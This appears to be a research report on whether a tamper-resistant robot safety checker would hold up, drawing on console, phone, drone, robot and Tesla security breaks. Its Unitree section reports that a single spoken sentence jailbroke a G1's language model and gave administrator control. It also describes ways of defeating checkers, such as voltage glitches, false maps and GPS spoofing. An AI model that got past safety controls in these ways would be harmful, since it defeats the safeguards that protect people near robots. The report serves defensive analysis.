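- A separate security processor controlled start-up, enforced rollback protection with fuses and recorded a hash of each stage.
- Each decryption key was available only during the stage that needed it, so code that ran later couldn't read it.
- The processor decrypted a game and then encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in main memory.
- System software was in read-only files that an update replaced as a whole, so a full restart returned the console to an approved state.

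Most of these layers were also replaceable. *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026) explains that Microsoft tied the kernel, hypervisor and firmware to keys that changed between versions, so breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt or run the next. Only the security processor's boot ROM couldn't be replaced, so Microsoft put its strongest defences there. The ROM contained about 19 kilobytes of code. Random delays made that code hard to time from outside, and the chip had no usable debug port.

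In 2024 an exploit called Collateral Damage tested this arrangement with a partial break. It used an app called Game Script to give owners full control of the virtual machine in which apps run. One of the exploit's developers said it wasn't a jailbreak, because it didn't reach the system that protects games (De Meo, *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*). Microsoft patched the flaw, withdrew the app and blocked it on consoles that already had it (Xbox One Research, *A few things have happened since the last news recap*, 2024).

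In crtasm's forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a person who worked on the exploit says that others later got decrypted games out of the console, which neither developer had thought possible. The comparable risk on a robot is that an owner who controls only Linux finds something useful that the secure world doesn't protect.

### The boot ROM break

In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed how to take control of the boot ROM. His attack, Bliss, lowers the processor's supply voltage at two precise moments during one start-up. The first drop stops the processor from turning on its memory protection, and the second makes it jump to the attacker's code.

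Each fault succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed together about once in 10,000 attempts (Semiconductor Engineering). If a modchip could make one attempt per second, the owner would wait almost three hours on average every time they turned on the console. An attempt on the Xbox 360 was 2,500 times as likely to work. Finding the right settings took campaigns of between 100,000 and several million restarts.

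The flaw lets an owner run unsigned code at every level and decrypt the console's firmware and games. Microsoft can't repair it with an update.

Gaasedelen showed Bliss only on the original 2013 Xbox One, and the attack requires removing parts from the circuit board and soldering a microcontroller to it. Microsoft said in *Hardening with Hardware* (Weston, 2018) that the later Xbox One X has protection against glitches. Nobody has publicly shown Bliss working on the One X, but that doesn't prove the console would resist a similar effort.

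Whether Microsoft met its $600 target depends on which cost one counts. The research must have cost far more, at least counting Gaasedelen's time. If someone turned the research into a modchip, hacking each further console might cost much less than $600. Before March 2026 neither cost mattered much to ordinary owners, because they had nothing to buy. TechSpot expects little practical harm to Microsoft now, because newer consoles have largely replaced this one.

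### Developer mode as an outlet

Since 2016, Xbox One owners have been able to switch a retail console into a developer mode and install their own apps. The mode doesn't let them copy games or interfere with the system, but many hobbyists mainly want emulators, which run games for older machines. According to Kotaku, the YouTube channel Modern Vintage Gamer suggested that developer mode probably removed much of the motivation to attack the console. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* also reports that parts of the community saw hacking it as unnecessary.

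The evidence that Microsoft planned it this way is weaker. A commenter in another copy of the Bliss thread recalls a Microsoft developer calling the mode a deliberate deterrent, meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. Michael Steil, who worked on running Linux on the first Xbox, had described the opposite policy on that console in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. Microsoft used one lock against Linux, unlicensed software and copied games, so breaking it for one purpose allowed all three.

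We can't tell how much the outlet, an official way for owners to run their own programs, contributed to the Xbox One's long survival, because the lock was also unusually strong. The PlayStation 3's weak lock lasted three years with an outlet and about one more without it. Together, the two consoles are reasonable evidence that an outlet delays the first break. Providing one costs a robot maker little, as long as the owner's programs can't reach the motors without passing the checker.

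### iPhones

Apple didn't open its App Store until 2008, so an owner who wanted to install a program on the first iPhone in 2007 had to unlock the phone. Hackers made that possible within a month of its release. For years afterwards, Apple fixed the flaws in each new version of its software, and hackers found more.

In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a boot ROM flaw in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple had launched those models between 2011 and 2017 and couldn't fix the flaw in them. An owner needed only a computer and a cable to run the exploit, but had to reconnect the phone and run it again after every restart. The exploit also didn't by itself break the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the keys behind the phone's passcode.

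On a robot with a similar flaw, every ordinary restart would restore the safety checker unless the owner left a small device connected to repeat the attack.

Public unlocks have since become rarer. The phones Apple launched in 2018 didn't have the checkm8 flaw, and they included hardware that makes memory errors harder to exploit. By the end of 2024, more than a year after Apple released iOS 17, nobody had published a full unlock for iOS 17 on those phones.

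Owners also had less reason to unlock their phones, because Apple had gradually added features that had once required unlocking. Anyone who found a serious flaw had a financial reason not to publish it. By 2019, Apple was offering up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and commercial brokers were offering more. Companies that sell spyware to governments have continued to break into current iPhones.

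A decline in public unlocks therefore suggests that hobbyists have become less of a threat, but it is weak evidence about well-funded attackers. A robot maker could probably repeat part of Apple's success by paying for flaws. It would have to compete with what a fleet owner or a state would pay for them, though, and few robot makers have Apple's budget.

### Phones that owners may unlock

Some Android makers let owners unlock their phones. On Google's Pixel phones sold without a carrier lock, an owner can turn on a setting, connect a computer and unlock the bootloader so that it accepts other software. The phone erases the user's data first, so that a thief can't read the data by unlocking the phone. It then shows a warning at each start-up, and its trusted execution environment includes the unlocked state in its attestation reports. Pixel owners can also install their own signing key and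 lock the phone again, which gives them secure boot with an operating system they chose.

An owner who uses this option doesn't have to attack anything, so he has no reason to look for a flaw or publish one. But he loses access to some services, including many banking apps.

When an owner installs unapproved software on many Samsung models, the phone burns a fuse, and features such as Samsung's payment service stop working for good, even if the owner later restores the original software. Anyone who inspects the phone can see that it was once unlocked. A similar fuse in a robot would be useful to an insurer or a court after an accident, though an owner could remove the evidence by replacing the whole computer.

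Not all phone makers give this permission, and those that do can withdraw it. Xiaomi makes owners apply and wait, and Samsung reportedly removed the unlocking option from its phones in its 2025 software.

A robot maker could copy the Pixel procedure and, when the owner unlocks the main computer, also erase the key that authorises motor commands along with the user's data. The owner could then study the software or reuse the computer, but the motors would no longer accept its commands. An owner who wants to move the robot with their own program would need something more like Xbox developer mode, in which the program runs freely but its commands still go through the checker.

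### How many owners unlock

Makers rarely publish unlocking rates, and many unlocked devices never connect to anything that could count them. The best available figures come from three devices that were fairly easy to unlock:

| Device | Unlocked or modified | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wii, around 2010 | More than 1 million running home-made software | 70 million sold | At least 1.4% |
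| Xbox 360, November 2009 | 600,000 to 1 million banned from Xbox Live | About 20 million members | 3–5% |
| iPhone and iPod touch, 2009 | About 4 million with Cydia installed | About 40 million sold | About 10% |

These figures are all rough. The Wii figure is a minimum, and the two numbers behind it may come from slightly different dates. The Xbox range comes from press reports, since Microsoft said only that it had banned a small percentage of members. The range also leaves out modified consoles that stayed offline or escaped detection. The iPhone estimate came from Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main source of software for unlocked iPhones, and so had an interest in a high number. It also dates from a time when an iPhone could do much less without being unlocked.

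Many of the banned Xbox owners had altered the program in the disc drive so that it reported copied discs as genuine, without running any unsigned code. The copied games still carried valid signatures, and the console's main lock worked as designed. A robot's owner could do the equivalent by leaving the checker unaltered and giving it a map with no people on it, and a survey that counted only altered checkers would not include that case.

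Still, by all three figures, most owners left the maker's software in place even when free or cheap ways to replace it were available. The share of Xbox One owners who replaced it before 2026 was presumably close to zero, because no public method gave control of the whole console.

If owners of 10,000 robots behaved like the Xbox Live members, between 300 and 500 of the robots would run without a working checker. The fleet would still have far fewer accidents than one with no checkers at all, but that would not be enough if a single robot could do serious harm.

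### What a ban changes

An owner who unlocks a PlayStation 4 loses access to Sony's online network. Prado argues that for people who value online play, this loss outweighs the benefit of unlocking. Nintendo gives each Switch its own certificate, which the console needs to connect, so the company can permanently ban one console without affecting others. Unlocking the software doesn't give the owner a new certificate.

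A ban doesn't restore the lock. The banned console still plays copied games offline, and its owner has less reason to return to the approved software, because that won't lift the ban. Bans mainly work by discouraging other owners from unlocking their consoles. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people they discourage, because owners who decide against unlocking aren't counted, and some of them would have left their consoles alone anyway.

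Boot ROM breaks make bans harder to apply. The commenter mike_hearn points out in crtasm's thread that someone who controls an Xbox One from its first instruction can hide software changes from Microsoft's servers, but can't as easily hide that the console is a 2013 model. Microsoft could therefore treat every original model with more suspicion, but that would also penalise honest owners. A hospital could similarly refuse every robot that uses a chip model whose security someone has broken, which would amount to a recall for a maker with thousands of those robots in service.

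The threat also works only if the owner uses what they would lose. Losing online service would do little to deter someone whose warehouse robot carries boxes without a network connection, or a console owner who only plays alone.

### What a robot maker can't copy from Xbox

Microsoft could protect the Xbox One by trusting a single chip because everything an owner wanted from the console passed through that chip. The games were encrypted, and only an approved processor could decrypt them, so an owner who replaced the main board with a PC could no longer play them. A robot could still move after the same swap, because any computer that can send the right signals to the motors can drive them without decrypting anything.

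Motor drivers that demand authorisation would narrow the gap, but the owner can replace those too. Microsoft didn't have to defend the television.

New games also gave Xbox owners a reason to keep updating. Once Microsoft repaired a flaw, an owner who stayed on the old version eventually couldn't play new releases, which is why the console's replaceable layers were so effective. A robot that can already carry boxes will carry them equally well next year without an update, so its owner gives up much less by keeping the old, flawed version.

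Microsoft also had a budget that few robot makers can match. It designed the processor with AMD and could spread the cost over tens of millions of consoles. Most robot makers buy a general-purpose module and inherit any flaws in its chip. For example, the Switch used NVIDIA's Tegra X1, which NVIDIA also sold in the Jetson TX1 and Jetson Nano. People trying to run their own software on the Switch therefore exposed a boot ROM flaw in chips that were also used in robots.

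Robots may also stay in use longer than consoles and phones. Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's lock more than five years after Microsoft had stopped making the console, when most of its commercial value had gone. A ten-year-old industrial arm is as strong as it was when new. If a robot's lock fails in its twelfth year, the robot may still have years of work ahead of it.

### Where robots have the advantage

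A robot that sells in small numbers should be a less attractive target than a popular console. Suppose that breaking a lock takes $1 million of research and that 5% of owners then use the result. For the 40 million Xbox 360s sold by the end of 2010, the research would cost 50 cents per unlocked console. For a robot that sold 10,000 units, it would cost $2,000 per unlocked robot, so anyone hoping to sell an unlocking kit would prefer the console. This protection disappears if the robot shares its chip with a more popular device, because somebody else may already have paid for the research.

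Robot owners also lack the financial motive that piracy gave console owners. An unlocked console could save its owner $60 on every game, and businesses grew up around selling modchips. Removing a robot's plan checker doesn't give the owner anything to copy. If the checker only blocks requests he would never make, he may not know it is there.

The low unlocking rates from consoles and phones apply only to a robot safety checker that rarely blocks ordinary requests. An owner whose robot kept refusing them would have a better reason to unlock it than most console owners had. Reducing false alarms may therefore protect a checker from ordinary owners better than another layer of hardware security would.

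The absence of piracy also matters less for whether someone first breaks the lock than for what happens afterwards. In the cases that *Playstation 3 Hacking* lists, the people who opened the device usually wanted to run Linux or home-made programs, and pirates later used their work. Robots attract the same kind of person. Flayols reprogrammed a Unitree motor so that people could use it elsewhere, not to remove a safety rule or make money.

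### Whether a lock breaks and whether most owners remove it

All six devices in the first table eventually ran unsigned code. On that record, a robot maker should expect somebody to unlock any popular model during its working life, perhaps within a year or two if the chip has a flaw like the Switch's. The sample is biased towards famous devices, which attract more attackers and publicity. But attackers still broke the Xbox One, which had an expert design, a large budget and an official way for owners to run their own code.

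Most owners, however, seem to have kept the maker's software, even on devices that were easy to unlock. Their reasons included the risk of bans, the effort involved and lack of interest. Robot owners could be at least as likely to keep the maker's software if the safety checkers cause little trouble and the owners are businesses that worry about liability.

Which of these results matters more depends on the harm the checker is meant to prevent. If it is meant to prevent collisions and kitchen fires, a few hundred unlocked robots reduce its benefit only slightly, because the benefit grows with the number of robots that still run it. But a bombing needs only one robot, and the person planning it can wait for someone else to publish a way to unlock a particular model and then buy that model, just as anyone who wants an unlocked Xbox One can now look for a second-hand console from 2013.

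## Robots, drones and cars whose owners removed the maker's limits

Robot makers have much less practice than console and phone makers at defending devices against their owners. There is no locked plan checker to study, so the nearest cases are those in which owners removed other limits, such as locks on features reserved for the expensive model and blocks on flying a drone in certain airspace.

### Paid features on a robot dog

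Unitree sold several versions of the Go1, the robot dog that came before the Go2. Only the most expensive, the EDU, officially accepted commands from a customer's own programs. In June 2023, Hackaday reported that a developer who disliked this restriction had written an alternative to Unitree's programming kit. Owners of the cheaper models could use it to make the dog walk or do push-ups, and to set the exact position or torque of individual limbs.

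Unitree's lock was an encrypted checksum, a short value calculated from the data it accompanies. The announcement, *Low Level hacked support for non EDU Unitree go1 dogs*, calls the restriction an "artificial pay for play limitation" and reports that the checksum no longer enforced it on any Go1. A message authentication code with a different secret key in each robot would have been much harder to forge.

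The Go2 followed in 2024. Unitree had kept the division between cheap and expensive models, but commenters on Hackaday's article reported that the cheaper Air and Pro versions now accepted EDU commands too.

These owners wanted features they hadn't paid for and weren't trying to make the robot more dangerous. But control over individual joints is also what someone would need to bypass a plan checker. If Unitree had protected a checker with the same lock, everyone who wanted to program a cheap Go1 would have had a reason to help break it. An official way for owners to run their own code, like the Xbox One's developer mode, would have removed that reason.

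### Full control over Bluetooth

On September 20, 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four Unitree models, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), these robots receive their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. Unitree encrypted the messages with keys built into the software, and Makris had published those keys in July. Anyone who had them could hide commands in the Wi-Fi settings, and the robot would run them with full administrator rights.

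An owner or a stranger standing nearby could use this flaw to stop a plan checker without opening the case, and an infected robot could infect others within Bluetooth range. Makris warned that an attacker could also block future updates without the owner noticing. He was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On September 29 it announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network. He added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Some owners may therefore break a maker's lock to protect themselves.

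In August 2026, after these fixes, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more ways to take full control of a G1, but could not verify which software versions fixed them. One started over Bluetooth, and according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the researcher Olivier Laflamme needed neither a password nor pairing.

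### Disabled movements on a humanoid

Unitree disabled some advanced movements on consumer versions of the G1, such as the G1 AIR. *Skynet Starter Kit*, which Qu, Xu and Xiao presented at a hacker conference in December 2025, describes how they turned these movements back on. Unitree had disguised the relevant programs by translating them into instructions for an invented processor, which the robot simulated. The researchers worked out what the instructions did and changed the software's checks for whether a movement was allowed.

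This is the Unitree case closest to removing a plan checker, because the researchers altered a program that blocked certain movements. Disguising the code slowed the researchers but offered no protection once they understood it.

Qu and colleagues also took control of the robot with a single spoken or typed sentence, which got its language model past its restrictions and let them run their own commands with administrator rights. A prompt jailbreak normally leaves a device's software unchanged, but this one let the attacker change anything. A checker that examined only movement plans would probably have missed the attack, since the harmful step was a command to the computer. If a robot's language model can run such commands, the checker has to be somewhere those commands can't reach, such as the secure world.

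The researchers wanted to warn makers, but they also asked whether people should make sure they fully control the robots around them. An owner who thinks so will see a locked checker as a limit on that control, whatever it blocks.

### Whether Unitree's robots check their software at start-up

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a Go2 robot that did not enforce secure boot. The Rockchip processor on its main board has a recovery mode that anyone can reach over USB. The researchers could use it to copy all of the robot's software without a password. The mode also allowed writing, so an owner could install an altered version that would survive a restart. The University of Southampton's laboratory couldn't log into the locked controller on its Go2, but an owner who can rewrite the storage doesn't need the password.

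The robot also had no secret key of its own to prove its identity, so it couldn't support attestation. Unitree's server registered a Go2 to anyone who supplied its serial number and used the shared Bluetooth key, so an attacker could claim a newly unpacked robot before its owner did.

It is less clear whether the G1 uses secure boot. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took one apart and found a newer Rockchip processor but no separate security chip. He lists the processor's secure boot as a concern because it has little public documentation and others have found gaps in it. His hardware analysis doesn't establish whether Unitree had switched it on. Qu and colleagues' altered programs did run, so either the start-up check didn't cover them or the researchers changed them after the robot had started.

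Unitree had put considerable effort into other protections. The G1 generates new passwords each time it starts and encrypts its configuration files in two layers. Mayoral-Vilches recovered the key to one layer, which is the same on every G1, in less than 0.02 seconds. The other layer depends on details of the individual robot, and he could not fully break it. He says this is probably the most elaborate security in any commercial robot, and Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call it the most mature they have seen.

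That praise is hard to check because his comparison with the rest of the industry is only ticks and crosses, with no supporting data. One tick is for having no secrets built into the software, although he had just recovered one. But if he is even roughly right, a Bluetooth message could take over the best-protected commercial robot of 2025.

The encryption would have done little to protect a plan checker anyway. A master program on the G1 starts and stops 22 others, including the one that controls walking. A checker would probably have been another of these programs, so someone with administrator rights could have used the master program to stop it without decrypting anything.

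### How DJI's drones enforced no-fly zones

In 2013 DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, introduced a safety check much closer to a plan checker. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas such as airports and prisons. If the pilot tried to enter one, the app showed a warning and the drone stopped (Fortune, 2015).

Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) found in *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* that the check ran in the flight controller, the small computer that sets the speed of the motors and decides whether the drone may take off. This was a good place for it because every command had to go through the flight controller, so a pilot couldn't avoid the check by sending commands from a different phone. The check also worked offline because the map was stored on the drone. RoboGuard, by contrast, doesn't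 run at a point that every command must go through.

DJI encrypted and signed the drones' software. Its more recent chips have a hardware root of trust, according to a certification document from DJI (2022). DroneDJ reports that DJI says secure boot makes it impossible to load unauthorised firmware. DJI therefore had most of the parts a locked plan checker would need several years before anyone built one.

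DJI also let pilots with permission to fly in a restricted area apply for a licence that unlocked the area.

### How owners got around them

By 2017, drone pilots were paying hundreds of dollars for unofficial modifications. Vice's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software* describes a seller that offered a circuit that interfered with a drone's GPS information, so that the drone would fly where it should have refused, and software that removed the Mavic Pro's limit on where it could fly. The seller also advertised modifications that removed altitude and speed limits.

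The circuit worked like the false map that could defeat RoboGuard. It gave DJI's check a false position, and the check ran correctly on it. DJI could have compared GPS with other sensors, but a drone in the open air has few ways to determine which city it is in without GPS.

On some drone models, pilots could escape the maker's limits by turning GPS off. They paid for modifications instead because they wanted to keep features that depend on GPS, such as automatic return to the take-off point. Plan checkers could likewise rely on sensors that the robot needs for its work, since an owner is less likely to disconnect them.

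The seller told Vice that his aerial video company started the business after DJI's limits stopped it from filming in places where local authorities had given it permission. He had an obvious interest in saying this, but DJI later acknowledged the same problem. DJI responded that its safety systems were "advisory" and that disabling them could make a drone behave unpredictably.

Schiller and colleagues later looked for flaws in newer models and found 16 in four of the five devices they tested. In the most relevant one, the DJI Mini 2's radio chip checked the signature on its software and then applied changes from an unsigned configuration file, so an attacker could alter the software just after it passed the check. Kaiser's attack on Jetson start-up also used an unsigned file. Schiller's team describes administrator access as a step towards disabling the no-fly zones. DJI fixed all the flaws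 the team reported.

IOActive's *Applying Fault Injection to the Firmware Update Process of a Drone* (2023) describes using electromagnetic pulses to attack the hardware of a Mavic Pro, which the security company chose because it wanted a drone with significant protection. SecurityWeek reported that initial results suggested the method could work efficiently even without inside knowledge of the drone, but the research was still under way. Owners of that model had little need for the method because the unofficial software had been on sale since 2017.

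The most recent test went better for DJI. OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) covers five months of work on two current models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E, and reports no problem rated above low risk. The testers could not unlock the handheld remote controls or change their firmware. DJI authorised the work, but OnDefend bought the consumer drones without telling the company.

This is useful evidence about the remote controls, but not about the no-fly check, which ran on the drone itself. OnDefend also doesn't list fault injection among its methods. sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026) argues more broadly that DJI presents legitimate but narrow tests as proof that its products are secure. A robot maker could mislead customers in the same way by advertising a test of its app as a test of its checker.

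### Why DJI replaced the limits with warnings

On January 13, 2025, DJI began replacing its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that let the pilot keep flying. It had started making the same change in January 2024 in places including Belgium, Germany, France and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2025).

DJI gave several reasons for removing its no-fly zones. Aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years they had not required drones to enforce no-fly zones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed that it has no such requirement, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). DJI's zones around airports also didn't always match the FAA's. A pilot could get the FAA's approval instantly and still have to wait for DJI staff to review an unlocking request by hand. This delay was worst for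 emergency services.

In 2025, DJI denied that American politics had influenced the decision and described the system as an educational tool that was never meant for enforcement. It had called the limits advisory as early as 2017, although the system did stop some drones from taking off. DJI did not cite owners breaking the lock as a reason for the decision.

Critics pointed to a collision in Los Angeles a few days earlier, when a small DJI drone damaged the wing of a plane fighting wildfires. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that the change removed the limits from drones of that size too. But the collision happened before the change, so it is better evidence of gaps in the old zones than of harm from removing them. DJI says it saw no increase in risk in Europe, though it gives no figures.

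For a plan checker, DJI's own removal of the limit matters more than any of the unlocks. DJI removed it with an ordinary update, which secure boot would have accepted because it came from DJI. A locked checker stays in place only as long as the maker wants it there. DJI's customers complained about false refusals, its competitors did not have to include the same check, and no regulator insisted on it. Makers of household robots would face the same pressures, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that household robots' checkers would refuse far more legitimate requests than DJI's map did.

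Regulators chose to identify pilots who break the rules rather than prevent violations. Most drones in the US must now broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which police can use to find the pilot. Pilots can turn this off on drones under 250 grams. Schiller and colleagues also showed that owners could falsify an earlier DJI system of this type. They used an ordinary phone app to report a false pilot position and changed the drone's serial number. Preventing such falsification requires signed data and protected keys, just as enforcing flight limits does.

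### Robot vacuum cleaners

Robot vacuums are the most common robots in people's homes, and some owners unlock them to keep maps of their rooms off the maker's servers. In 2017, the researchers Dennis Giese and Daniel Wegemer showed how to install other software on a Xiaomi model. Roborock, which built that vacuum for Xiaomi, later added secure boot to some of its own models, and Giese found ways to break into several of those.

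Many of these owners use Valetudo, a free program that replaces the connection to the maker's servers but leaves the original navigation software running. Unlocking a robot doesn't always remove everything the maker installed. A hobbyist might also leave a plan checker in place if it didn't interfere with what he wanted, but he could remove it whenever he chose.

Security standards for robot vacuums mainly protect owners from outsiders, so a certificate doesn't show how well a vacuum would resist an owner's attempts to remove its limits. DJI lists three certificates for its ROMO vacuum, including one for a European standard on the security of connected household products. A recent flaw described by Modern Robotics & A.I., which let strangers control other people's Shark vacuums, shows why protection from outsiders is needed.

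### Tesla's Autopilot computer

Tesla's Autopilot computer is much better protected than the Unitree robots. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin broke its protection in 2023 by voltage glitching a board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. One of their aims was to reach data that Tesla's security kept from outsiders. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* explains that the car's camera recordings and sensor data could help investigate crashes.

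They also confirmed the existence of "Elon Mode", a hidden setting that reportedly lets the car drive without reminding the driver to hold the wheel. The reminders are a safety check, and Tesla had built in a way to turn them off. If a robot's checker has a similar setting for the maker's staff, an owner who gains control of the software can use it to turn the checker off without altering it. The safest approach is to leave such a setting out of the software that customers receive.

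The team later attacked the next version of the computer, which Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4*, the slides from a talk on this work by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes a conventional root of trust, in which the chip stores a hash of Tesla's main certificate. A brief drop in voltage made the chip accept a replacement certificate.

Of 60,083 attempts, 292 succeeded, or about one in 206. The equipment made 33 attempts a second, so the average wait was about six seconds, compared with hours for the Xbox One attack. The researchers tested only one Tesla chip, and others might be harder or easier to glitch. However, the researchers found no new defences against glitches since the previous version.

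Tesla encrypts the weights of its driving models and decrypts them only inside the neural network processor's secure memory. This shows that a commercial machine can keep large models in protected memory, which would be difficult with TrustZone alone. But the key to the weights passed through another processor's memory, and the researchers list it among the secrets that an attacker can extract. The chip's root keys seem safe, because a dedicated circuit uses them without copying them into memory. A robot maker should store the key that authorises motor commands in the same way.

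The team had separately unlocked the computer behind Tesla's touchscreen. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) lists curiosity, replacing the software and activating locked features as reasons to do this. According to Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*, the features could include heated rear seats and the Full Self-Driving package, and the researchers thought Tesla would find the attack hard to prevent. As with the Go1, charging for something the machine can already do gives ordinary owners a reason to want the lock broken.

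### Which cases test a strong lock

Most of these cases provide little evidence of what a well-built lock could do, because the lock was weak or missing. It is more useful to ask whether secure boot, anchored in the chip and covering every file, would have kept each limit in place.

| Case | Did the machine have hardware-anchored secure boot? | Would a sound version have kept the limit? |
|---|---|---|
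| Go1 and Go2 paid features | Not enforced on the Go2, unknown on the Go1 | Not if the robot accepts forged commands from another computer |
| Rewriting the Go2's storage | Not enforced | Yes |
| Unitree Bluetooth flaws | Not enforced on the Go2, unclear on the others | No, but a restart could undo the attacker's changes |
| Disabled movements on the G1 | Unclear | Only against changes that survive a restart |
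| DJI GPS circuit | Unclear for 2017 models | No, because the software is unchanged |
| DJI Mini 2 radio software | Signed, but one file was left out | Yes |
| DJI's switch to warnings | Yes on recent models | No, because DJI signed the change |
| Tesla Autopilot | Yes | Only if the chip also resists glitches |

Secure boot would clearly have helped in two of the eight cases. The others needed authenticated commands, better software, isolation, trustworthy sensors or a maker that wanted to keep the limit.

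Of these machines, Tesla's computer is the best test of strong secure boot, because researchers had to attack the chip itself. They succeeded against two generations of it. NVIDIA's Tegra X2 failed in a similar way. Both results show that secure boot without protection against glitch attacks won't stop a skilled owner, but neither chip had the defences that Microsoft gave the Xbox One. DJI's drones are a weaker test, because the cheapest ways around the no-fly zones didn't involve breaking secure boot. None of these machines combined a glitch-resistant chip with an isolated checker and motors that accept only authorised commands, so that design remains untested on a robot.

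The evidence about how makers handle security flaws is stronger. Mayoral-Vilches writes that researchers had classified more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in robots by 2020 and that makers often left them unrepaired for years. His company benefits from that claim, but Unitree's handling of the Bluetooth flaw fits it.

Unitree's security may look worse than its competitors' partly because its robots are cheap. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on them because they are available and affordable. Unitree's Go2 starts at $1,600 and Boston Dynamics' Spot at $75,000, according to iFixit, so many fewer people can afford to take a Spot apart. A high price doesn't guarantee good security, though. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw that let outsiders hijack a military-style robot dog through an open administration page.

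## Robots and open models that never had the checker

Even a maker who combined a glitch-resistant chip, an isolated checker and authenticated motor commands would protect only its own robots. An owner who doesn't want a plan checker could buy a robot that never had one and control it with an open-weight model, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download and run. This objection, the substitution argument, has four steps:

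1. Capable open-weight robot models exist.
2. They run on computers that an owner can buy.
3. Such a computer can drive a useful robot body.
4. The owner therefore doesn't need to break any lock.

Better chips can't weaken this argument, because it doesn't rely on a flaw in the hardware protections. Its strength depends mostly on what the owner wants the robot to do.

### Models that anyone can download

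The planner in the RoboGuard tests wrote a list of commands for other software to carry out. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces joint movements directly from camera images and an instruction. It may never write out a plan, so a checker like RoboGuard, which reads commands such as `goto`, would have nothing to check. An owner who switches to a VLA can lose the commands the checker needs as well as the lock.

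Several companies released open robot models in the second half of 2026. Xiaomi published Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on August 5, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). Unitree followed on September 10 with UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a model for humanoids. Unitree says a single model handled 64 tabletop and whole-body tasks on real robots, according to 凤凰网's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026).

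Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) describes a third release, a 27-billion-parameter model that predicts video and robot actions together. Its Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and doesn't require a safety checker. Runway also published the code for fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples from the owner's robot. Runway's partners have already run Praxis-1 on a legged humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot.

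A stricter licence might give Runway grounds to sue a business that removed a required checker, but owners planning an attack, who matter most here, are unlikely to worry about copyright.

Open models are also fairly interchangeable on easy tasks. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared six that anyone can run and found that the best and worst were only 1.58 percentage points apart under clean test conditions. The models differed much more in how well they handled disturbances and changes to the instructions.

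### How far the open models trail

Physical Intelligence, which develops robot models, has published two of them, π0 and π0.5. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced that customers can use its newest models through a cloud service. The company describes the latest one as more capable and quicker to adapt, but gives no figures. In Runway's comparison, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of attempts on NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard and π0.5 in 28.0%, but Runway lists no result for Physical Intelligence's newer models.

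Better measurements exist for general-purpose closed models, which can also control robots. In autumn 2026, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them against five VLAs, including π0.5, on real robots in homes, offices, factories and other everyday places. In 901 direct comparisons on the same task, the closed models made more progress in 394 and the VLAs in 265, with 242 ties. On average, the closed models led by only 5.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led by 11 to 12 points, but Grok 4.7 trailed the VLAs by 7.5.

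None of these systems was reliable. No model finished more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task, and together they finished 0.4% of attempts at the hardest tasks. A small gap between two unreliable systems doesn't show that the open one is good enough for an owner's purpose.

Fine-tuning improved the results. Nguyen and colleagues trained each VLA on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot and in the same place as the test. π0.5 then completed 84% of its trials on a Franka research arm and 93.6% on a pair of smaller arms. An owner who needs a robot to do one particular task, and can record demonstrations of it, may get good results from an open model.

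The gap is very large for unfamiliar and intricate work. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 90 simulated puzzles, such as separating interlocked parts or guiding an object through a gap barely wider than itself. The models wrote their own control programs and had one attempt, using only the robot's sensors. Four closed models solved 29–43% of the puzzles, and three open-weight models solved 4–7%. Four public VLAs, without fine-tuning, solved none of the 18 puzzles designed for their type of arm.

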